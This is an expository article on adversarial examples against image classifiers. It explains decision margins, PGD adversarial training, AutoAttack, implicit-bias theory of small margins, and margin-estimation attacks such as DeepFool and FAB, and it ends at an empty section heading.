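# Adversarial examples and the margin: training classifiers with the gradient of their distance to the decision boundary

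## What is an adversarial example, and what does the margin measure?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a slight change so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Usually the input is a photograph. Each pixel changes too little to notice, but a network that had recognised the object now names a different one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that were hard to see. Researchers have since trained hundreds of networks to resist such changes. Some defences train the network to move its decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the predicted label changes, away from the data. The distance from an input to this boundary is the input's margin.

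Small adversarial changes can cause more errors than much larger random noise. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor way to estimate the distance to the nearest misclassified input, which is very small in ordinary networks.

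### Logits, norms and the attacker's budget

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Much of the research on margins uses CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has three colour values, so an input is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier returns ten logits.

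A norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed, as measured by the chosen norm.

On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Digital images commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that such images discard any detail finer than 1/255, and that a sensible classifier should ignore changes below that precision, which is one eighth of the usual budget. Another customary budget is 0.5 in ℓ2. The two are not interchangeable,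 because changing all 3,072 values by eight steps stays within the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

Both figures come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. It took its budgets from earlier work, which had chosen them so that no allowed change should alter the true label. These budgets are largely a convention. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) calls the choice of ε generally arbitrary and cites evidence that common budgets allow changes people can see.

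RobustBench also assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the whole network, including its weights. Such an attacker can calculate how each logit responds to each pixel and follow that gradient towards a mistake. The assumption is demanding but justified, because keeping the weights secret only makes the decision boundary harder to find and doesn't move it.

### Two quantities called "margin"

The literature uses the word "margin" for two different things. The logit margin, φ, is the true class's logit minus the highest of the other logits. It is positive when the network classifies the input correctly, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where φ is zero. The margin proper, R, is the distance from a correctly classified input x to the nearest point x̂ of that boundary:

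R(x) = min ‖x̂ − x‖ over all x̂ with φ(x̂) = 0

These definitions come from Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. Ding and colleagues give an equivalent one, the length of the "shortest successful perturbation". Szegedy and colleagues posed nearly the same problem in 2013, but they targeted a chosen wrong class and required the altered image's pixel values to stay between 0 and 1. The formula above omits this pixel constraint. Adding it can only lengthen the distance, because it rules out some candidate points.

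So φ is a gap between two outputs, in whatever units the logits happen to have, and R is a distance between two inputs, in units of pixel value. A linear classifier with two inputs and two classes makes the difference concrete. Suppose its logit margin is

φ(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

and the input is the point (3, 4). Then φ = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to bring φ down by 20.

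The distance to the boundary depends on the norm. In ℓ2, φ falls fastest in the direction opposite the weight vector (3, 4), which has length 5, so φ falls by 5 per unit of distance and the boundary is 4 away. In ℓ∞, the attacker can move both coordinates by the full amount at once, which lowers φ by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit, so the boundary is only 20/7 away. In ℓ1, it is best to put the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the larger weight.

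| Norm of the change | Fall in φ per unit | Margin R | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (1/7, 8/7) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 5 | (3, −1) |

The numbers in the second column are the ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of the weight vector, in that order. Each is the dual of the norm used to measure the attacker's change. If that change has a limited ℓp norm, the most it can shift a linear score is the limit times the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The margin of a linear classifier is therefore |φ(x)| divided by the dual norm of its weights. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives this formula for all three cases. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the margin geometrically, as the radius at which a ball growing around x first touches the boundary. For ℓ∞ the ball is a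 cube, and in the example it touches the boundary at a corner.

Doubling all three coefficients gives φ(x) = 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10, which doubles the logit margin at (3, 4) to 40. The weight vector's length also doubles, to 10, so the ℓ2 margin is 40/10 = 4, as before. The boundary has not moved, because 6x₁ + 8x₂ = 10 and 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 are the same line. With φ(x) = 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 200, the logit margin at (3, 4) rises to 50 while the distance to the boundary shrinks to 1. Xu and colleagues point out that larger logit margins need not go with larger margins. This matters for training because a network can raise φ on every image just by scaling up its last layer, and an attacker would still need exactly the same change to the image.

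For a linear classifier, switching norms multiplies every input's margin by the same constant, so the order of inputs from most to least vulnerable stays the same. This need not hold when the boundary is curved. Göpfert and colleagues place points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola and show that their ℓ∞ distances differ, so a margin is incomplete unless its norm is stated.

### From margins to robust accuracy

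Papers on defences usually report two accuracies rather than the margins themselves. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. An attacker with budget ε can change a correct classification only if the boundary lies within ε of the input. So robust accuracy at ε is the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose distance to the boundary, R, is greater than ε.

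In a test set of five images, a network might get one wrong, which by convention has a margin of zero, and classify the other four correctly with margins of 2, 5, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255. Clean accuracy is then 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and zero at 12/255. Robust accuracy plotted against the budget ε falls in a step at each image's margin, so the curve contains the whole distribution of margins. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call it the robustness–perturbation curve in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The area under it equals the average margin, which is 5.6/255 here.

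Testing at a single budget gives only one point of that curve, and which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives an example in which, at some budget, one classifier is perfectly robust and the other fails on half its inputs. At twice that budget, the first fails on every input and the second still fails on only half.

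All this assumes that R is known, but for a neural network it generally isn't. Unlike the weights of a linear classifier, the gradient of a network's φ varies with the input, and no simple formula gives the distance to the boundary. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it infeasible in practice for large cases. Researchers instead estimate robust accuracy by attacking the network. A successful attack at distance d proves that R is at most d, but a failed attack doesn't prove that R is larger, since a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can make the network look more robust than it is.

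### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The most common defence puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the true label and δ is the attacker's change. L is the training loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand it. The objective does not include R, and every input gets the same ε regardless of its distance to the boundary.

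Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ budget one step is

new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the input changes. The step keeps only the sign of each component, so every pixel value moves by the same amount α, up or down. The projection Π then limits each pixel value's total change from the original image to at most ε.

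On the linear example, with α = 1 and a budget of 2, the attack goes from (3, 4) to (2, 3) and then (1, 2), and φ falls from 20 to 13 to 6. A third step would lead to (0, 1), but the projection returns the point to (1, 2), and the attack fails. With a budget of 3, the third step is allowed, φ falls to −1, and the classifier is wrong. These results agree with the ℓ∞ margin of 2.86, which lies between the two budgets. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier proposed a one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, which uses the whole budget at once. One step is enough for a linear model, but a network's gradient changes direction along the way, so several small steps usually work better.

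Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered images in the ordinary way. Mądry and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Their network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. The same network's robust accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

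### AutoAttack

That dependence on the attack was a serious problem for the field, because the people who proposed a defence usually also chose and tuned the attack that tested it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, answered with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network:

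- APGD on cross-entropy is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims in turn at nine wrong classes. In its basic form this loss is −φ divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, so it searches for the nearest boundary point instead of the highest loss within a budget.
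- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The RobustBench evaluation runs four attacks one after another, each only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed. An image counts as robust if all four fail.

The ratio in the second attack avoids the scaling problem from the linear example, because doubling every logit doubles both the numerator and denominator and leaves the loss unchanged. Cross-entropy does change with the scale of the logits. If the logits are large enough, the network assigns its answer a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although the boundary has not moved. This is one form of gradient masking, in which attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist within the budget.

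Croce and Hein's results strongly support using a variety of attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD on cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 89.48%, and targeted APGD reduced it to zero. On another, FAB failed on every image that the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. For 48 of 49 networks from published defences (leaving out those with random components), AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did comparatively well, falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Because AutoAttack's settings are fixed, it also puts different defences through the same test, which rarely happened before.

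Scionis and colleagues mainly object to the use of a single budget. When they moved ε beyond the usual value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. Even in their tests, AutoAttack performs well as an ℓ∞ attack, scoring between 98.3% and 99.7% on 13 networks held back for testing. The score measures how close an attack's curve comes to the best result that a large pool of attacks achieves on each image, with 100% as a perfect match.

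It remains the standard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 budget. The most robust of them has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. At least 18% of the test images are therefore classified correctly by that network but lie within 8/255 of its decision boundary.

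## Why do ordinarily trained networks have small margins?

For a linear classifier, ordinary training tends to make the smallest margin as large as possible. The support vector machine, or SVM, does so by design. Among all the straight boundaries that separate two classes, it picks the one farthest from its closest training point. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a classifier that returns the sign of w·x, φ is y(w·x) and the ℓ2 margin is φ/‖w‖, as before. The SVM fixes the arbitrary scale of w by requiring φ to be at least 1 on every training input. The closest input then has a margin of 1/‖w‖, and the problem becomes

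minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input i

The SVM solution is the linear separator that keeps all the training inputs safe from the largest ℓ2 attack. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) cites a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues that logistic regression, trained by gradient descent on almost any linearly separable dataset, converges to the direction of the SVM solution, which gives the same boundary. Researchers call this an implicit bias because the training objective doesn't explicitly require a large margin. Neural networks have a similar bias, but it doesn't make them robust.

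### A max-margin problem in the space of weights

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and return zero otherwise, have this property if they have no bias terms, and L is then the number of layers. Once such a network classifies its training set correctly with a low enough loss, further training drives the loss towards zero and the weights towards infinity. The direction of the weight vector θ, which alone determines the boundary, tends towards a solution of

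minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input i

This amounts to maximising the smallest logit margin relative to ‖θ‖^L. The limit is a "solution" in a weak sense, because Lyu and Li proved only that it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every optimum must satisfy but other points can satisfy too. These conditions guarantee the optimum for linear models but not for deep networks.

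The problem has the same form as the SVM's, with θ in place of w. In a linear classifier, ‖w‖ is both the size of the weights and the rate at which φ changes with the input. In a network, however, ‖θ‖ is only the size of the weights in all the layers. The distance to the boundary depends on how steeply φ falls as the input moves, and a network with a smaller ‖θ‖ can have a steeper φ because many units can respond to the same perturbation.

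Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example that one can check by hand. Take d training inputs in d dimensions, where input i has √d in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Half have label +1 and half −1. Two networks, each with one hidden ReLU unit per input, both give every training input a logit margin of exactly 1:

- In the robust network, unit j has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. Only one unit is active at each training input, and the others stay off until the input has moved by √d/2. Changing the label takes a perturbation of at least that length.
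- In the fragile network, unit j has weights xⱼ/d and no bias. Every other unit is exactly at its threshold, so a small perturbation can switch on all the units of the opposite class together. Each contributes little, but there are d/2 of them. A perturbation of length 2√2 takes the output from 1 to −1, and it crosses the boundary halfway, at √2.

With d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, the robust network's margins are at least 27.7 and the fragile network's are at most 1.42. Yet ½‖θ‖² is d + 2 for the robust network and (d + 1)/2 for the fragile one, so the fragile network does better on the max-margin problem.

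Their theorem covers every KKT solution for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. It assumes that the m training inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d, that at least a fixed share c of them have each label, and that m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. Subtracting a single vector, proportional to the sum of all yᵢxᵢ, from the positive inputs and adding it to the negative ones then changes the network's label for every training input. The vector's length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). If p is at most a·d for some constant a below 1, there is also a robust network with m hidden units that classifies the data so that changing any label takes a perturbation longer than (1 − a)√d/4.

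The gap between these two lengths depends on the data. With about d nearly orthogonal inputs, the harmful perturbation stays bounded in length as d grows. With about √d/log d random inputs, its length grows roughly as d^(1/4), still far below √d. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with up to d^1.5 random training inputs, more than the theorem covers. One short perturbation still changed the label of every input whose logit margin was at or near the smallest, and these inputs made up at least 92% of the training set. The perturbation size was almost the same for network widths from 100 to 8,000 units.

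The theorem covers only training inputs, and it requires fewer of them than there are dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for data in k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, each at distance √d from the origin. With at least about k·(ln d)² training inputs, every KKT solution classifies new inputs accurately. But a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller label's share of the clusters, changes the network's label for almost all of them. The data allow large margins, since a network with one unit per cluster is just as accurate, and changing its label takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. When the clusters are tight, even nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training input, is accurate and robust.

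### How fast the limit arrives

All these theorems describe where training ends up if it runs forever. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied how fast training approaches that limit in nearly the simplest case, a network with two ReLU units and two training points at −1 and +1 on a line. The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1, and the implicit bias does lead training to it. However, for almost every initialization, the shortfall from the best margin shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

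The margin approaches its best value slowly because the boundary sits at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where w and b are the units' weights and biases. The numerator settles at a constant set by the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as fast as ln t. Under a standard random initialisation, the numerator settles above 1 in about 10% of successful runs. In those runs, coming within 0.01 of the best margin requires a denominator of about 100, and so on the order of e^100 steps. This initialisation sets both biases to zero, so the boundary starts at 0, and training first moves it away and then brings it back very slowly.

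Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to be faster, but they proved the rate only for two units. They also cite Min and Vidal (2025), who proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) finds robust networks on clustered data if a polynomial version of ReLU replaces the usual one. So not all networks have the harmful bias.

### The smallest margin and the average margin

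A classifier that maximises the smallest margin may still be a poor defence, because robust accuracy depends on the margins of all inputs. Suppose one class has nine inputs at (10, 0) and one at (1, 3), and the other class is its reflection through the origin. A vertical boundary through the origin gives the nine a margin of 10 and the tenth a margin of 1, an average of 9.1. The SVM tilts the boundary until all ten have a margin of √10, about 3.16. This roughly triples the smallest margin but cuts the average by about two thirds, and robust accuracy at a budget of 5 falls from 90% to zero.

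Wu and Yu found this pattern when they trained logistic regression to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 1 apart, a linearly separable task for which the margins have an exact formula. The smallest margin rose towards the SVM's value throughout training. The average margin fell sharply after the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and kept falling after the training error reached zero. The average margin also fell on test images, but the test error did not rise, which rules out ordinary overfitting.

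They then repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network, each on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. All six models showed the same opposite movements. At the end of standard training, the average ℓ2 margin on CIFAR-10 was 0.17 for the one-hidden-layer network and 0.09 for the convolutional one. Adding a term to the loss that rewards larger average margins raised these to 0.54 and 0.31. Clean accuracy fell from 54.04% to 50.36% for the one-hidden-layer network and from 78.77% to 78.12% for the convolutional one, so the convolutional network could have had a much larger average margin with nearly the same accuracy.

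The evidence is weaker for networks than for logistic regression. Wu and Yu estimated the networks' margins on 500 random images by dividing logit differences by the steepest gradient they found near each image. These estimates do not fit well with the results of their own attacks. The standard convolutional network on MNIST has an estimated average margin of 1.01, but it kept 87.52% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2.0. If that accuracy were right, the average margin would be at least 1.75, so either the estimates are too low or the attack missed many adversarial examples.

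Lyu and Li also reported that longer training noticeably improved ℓ2 robustness on both training and test images. They trained for up to 10,000 epochs, some of them with a rising learning rate, whereas Wu and Yu trained for 200. An early fall followed by a slow recovery, as in the two-unit example, would fit both findings, though neither experiment tests that explanation. Wu and Yu note that the two margins need not conflict, for instance on highly symmetric data.

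### Predictive but fragile features

A rival explanation starts from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels of ±1, they call it useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation in the budget:

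useful: average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ > 0

robustly useful: average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ > 0

Standard training rewards accuracy alone, so the network learns any useful feature, including those that a tiny perturbation can reverse. A two-dimensional model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud shows the effect on the margin. The classes have means of ±1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and ±0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 250. It makes almost no errors, but the centre of each class is only 0.12 from the boundary. Using the first direction alone would raise that distance to 1 and the error rate to 2.3%.

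To test the idea on images, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network misclassified it, and then relabelled it with the class the network had predicted. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on the original test images. When the new classes were chosen at random, it classified 63.3% correctly (guessing would give 10%). When all images of a class were relabelled as the same other class, so that learning from their visible content would lead to wrong answers, it still classified 43.7% correctly. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. These results are strong evidence that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes. They also explain why an adversarial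 example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same fragile features.

A second experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and found that standard training on them gave substantial robust accuracy. When Crawford and colleagues replicated this, the network trained on such images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the fragile-features account as purely data-based. According to Crawford and colleagues, they took this gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues conclude instead that the network had learned fragile features again from the supposedly cleaned images.

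They also found adversarial examples that fragile features do not explain. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different random starts and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks changed this average by less than a tenth of its typical difference between images of the two classes. Such perturbations exploit a quirk of the attacked network. At 8/255, the usual budget, only 0.2% of successful attacks were of this kind, so fragile features account for nearly all of them. But the margin depends on the smallest successful perturbation, and at that scale quirks of the individual network matter a good deal.

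### Where the two accounts differ

The two explanations overlap more than the papers suggest. In Frei and colleagues' clustered data, the perturbation that fools the trained network points along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. That direction also predicts the label of almost every new input, so it is a useful, fragile feature. Both explanations therefore predict perturbations that work on many inputs and carry over between networks.

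The two accounts differ on whether accuracy requires the fragile feature. In the clustered data, accuracy doesn't require it, and the small margins come from the training method's bias toward small weights. In the Gaussian example, dropping the fragile direction reduces accuracy whatever the training method. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but standard training doesn't find it, so their account allows for both situations and doesn't predict which one holds for photographs. The implicit-bias theorems give explicit perturbation sizes, but only for two-layer networks on idealised data and in the limit of endless training.

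## How is the distance to the decision boundary estimated?

In principle, one can compute the margin of a ReLU network exactly. At a given input, each hidden unit is either on or off. As long as this pattern of on and off units stays the same, the logits are linear and the distance formula for linear classifiers applies. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, about 10³⁰ for 100 units, and the nearest boundary point may lie in the region of any of them.

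There is probably no fast way to compute the distance exactly for every classifier. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. The proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so that finding an adversarial example means finding values that make the formula true, a problem with no known fast solution. Approximating the distance is also hard. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of about ln n of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation for a network with n units.

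These are worst-case results about specially constructed networks, and exact solvers do finish on small trained ones. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that these solvers require too much computation for large, normally trained networks. In practice, researchers therefore estimate R with attacks.

The length of a successful perturbation is only an upper bound on R, and it doesn't show how much smaller R might be. Scionis and colleagues tighten the bound by running many attacks and keeping the shortest successful perturbation for each image. If one attack finds perturbations of lengths 3 and 6 on two images and another finds lengths 5 and 4, each attack averages 4.5, but the shortest perturbations for each image average 3.5.

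Marro and Lombardi compared the distances found by a pool of seven attacks with exact distances on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The pool overestimated the distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. This is encouraging, but nobody can run the same check on a large network. A lower bound on R requires a different method that proves something about every input within a given distance.

### The first-order estimate

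The quickest estimate treats the network as a linear classifier. For a small perturbation δ,

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + ∇ₓφ(x)·δ

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the margin formula for linear classifiers applies, with the gradient in place of the weights. The shortest perturbation that brings it to zero has the ℓp length

r = φ(x) / ‖∇ₓφ(x)‖_q

where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. This r is the first-order estimate of R. With more than two classes, one should calculate the ratio for each rival class and take the smallest, because the class with the second-highest logit need not be the nearest. A rival that is 2 logits behind, with a gap that closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, is 2 away. Another that is 3 logits behind, with a gap that closes at a rate of 6, is only 0.5 away.

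According to *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), the estimate is exact for a ReLU network when the linearised boundary is no farther from x than the edge of the region in which the network is linear. Otherwise the gradient can change on the way to the boundary, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

For example, the one-input function φ(x) = 1 − x² has its decision boundary at x = 1 and x = −1. For positive x, the slope has size 2x, and dividing φ(x) by it gives the distance estimate (1 − x²)/(2x).

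| x | φ(x) | Size of slope | First-order estimate | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 0.106 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 0.9 |

At x = 0 the slope is zero and the estimate is infinite, although the boundary is 1 away. A function that is flat near the data can make the estimate much too large, which is a danger for any training method that rewards large estimates. The estimate can also be too small. For φ(x) = (2 − x)² − 1, which is steep at first and then levels off, the estimate at x = 0 is 3/4 and the true margin is 1. So the first-order estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the margin, unlike the length of a successful attack, which is an upper bound.

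Flat regions occur in trained networks as well. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured decision boundaries with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack. When they trained networks long past the point of best test loss, inputs far from the boundary increasingly had tiny loss gradients, many of which the computer rounded to zero. A zero gradient gives the attack's single step no direction, and the attack measured the boundary poorly at such points. They advise using another attack there. They give no figures for this observation, which mainly concerns inputs that were not chosen to be close to the training data. Part of the effect may come from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident, and not from φ itself.

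### DeepFool: linearise again after each step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, improved on the single estimate by repeating it. Their attack works as follows:

1. Linearise the logits at the current point and find the nearest linearised boundary among all the rival classes.
2. Move to the closest point on that boundary.
3. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise return to the first step.

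The steps can converge to the boundary without crossing it, so the attack lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% at the end. For two classes, the steps are those of Newton's method for finding a zero of φ.

DeepFool's repeated steps help when the first step falls short of the boundary. With φ(x) = (2 − x)² − 1, starting from 0, the steps lead to 0.75, 0.975 and 0.9997, and the extra 2% carries the point across the boundary at 1. With φ(x) = 1 − x², starting from 0.5, the first step goes to 1.25, past the boundary at 1. DeepFool stops there because the label has changed, so its distance of 0.75 is the same as the first-order estimate. Two more steps would have led to 1.025 and then 1.0003. Starting from 0.1, it stops at 5.05.

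In more than one dimension there is a second source of error. Each step of DeepFool starts from the latest point and ignores the original input, so it can reach the boundary at a point that is not the nearest to that input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. It was still a large improvement on earlier methods. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 3.0% of the image's own ℓ2 length, compared with 3.9% for the slower method of Szegedy and colleagues and 13% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is a little unfair, because they gave it the same ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

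### FAB: stay close to the original input

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack keeps DeepFool's linearisation and adds a pull towards the original input. At each step, it projects both the current point and the original input onto the nearest linearised boundary. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, so it also lies on the linearised boundary. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Croce and Hein give the original input's projection a weight of at most 0.1.

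Suppose the original input is (0, 0), the current point is (3, 0) and the linearised boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 4. DeepFool would move to (3.5, 0.5), which is 3.54 from the original. The original's projection onto the line is (2, 2), at a distance of 2.83. FAB gives this projection a weight of 0.1 and moves to (3.35, 0.65), which is 3.41 from the original. The weight is small because the linearisation is only reliable near the current point, but the small shifts towards the original add up over many steps.

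FAB also continues after finding an adversarial example. It records the point if it is the closest so far, moves 10% of the way back towards the original input, and linearises again. On φ(x) = 1 − x², starting from 0.5, it first reaches 1.25, as DeepFool does. It then moves back to 1.175 and steps to 1.013, and after moving back again it reaches 1.001. The distance falls from 0.75 to 0.513 and then 0.501. These figures leave out a 5% lengthening of each step, which helps the attack cross the boundary. FAB ends with a short search along the line between the original input and the best point, to try to shorten the perturbation further.

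FAB's projection keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, while DeepFool projects without this limit and clips the values afterwards, which can move the point off the linearised boundary. Very large logits can stop PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but they do not stop FAB, because it divides a difference of logits by the gradient of that difference.

They also compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with five ℓ2 budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 44.9% under PGD and 35.6% under FAB, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Across the 30 cases, robust accuracy under DeepFool was up to 91.4 percentage points higher than under the best attack, and under FAB at most 1.6 points higher. On a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, PGD did slightly better than FAB in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. But PGD needs a new run for every budget, whereas one run of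 FAB gives a distance for each image, from which robust accuracy can be calculated at every budget.

Xu and colleagues checked whether FAB's points satisfy the conditions for a nearest boundary point. In ℓ2, the line from x to x̂ must meet the boundary at a right angle, so it must be parallel to the gradient of φ at x̂. More than 90% of the points passed, although the test allowed an angle of up to 37 degrees between the two. In ℓ∞, the gradient must be zero for every pixel value that has changed by less than the full distance, because otherwise changing that value further would make it possible to reach the boundary at a smaller distance from x. About 85% of points passed a loose version of the ℓ∞ tests after 100 steps, but after 20 steps hardly any met the zero-gradient condition. Even if every point passed, this would only show that there is no nearer boundary point close by, and there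 might still be one in a different direction.

The shape of the boundary also affects how well these attacks work. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary's curvature near 50 CIFAR-10 test images and found it flatter after adversarial training. This should help FAB, which approximates the boundary with a plane once it reaches it. A flatter boundary does not fix the first-order estimate, which depends on how φ behaves between the input and the boundary. For example, with two inputs, φ = 1 − x₁² has straight boundaries, but the estimate is as wrong as before.

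Paiton and colleagues also found many perpendicular directions in which the boundary is only slightly farther away than in the best direction they found. An attack that picks a slightly wrong direction may therefore still estimate the distance well, which could help explain the small errors that Marro and Lombardi measured.

### AN-PGD and DDN: separate direction from length

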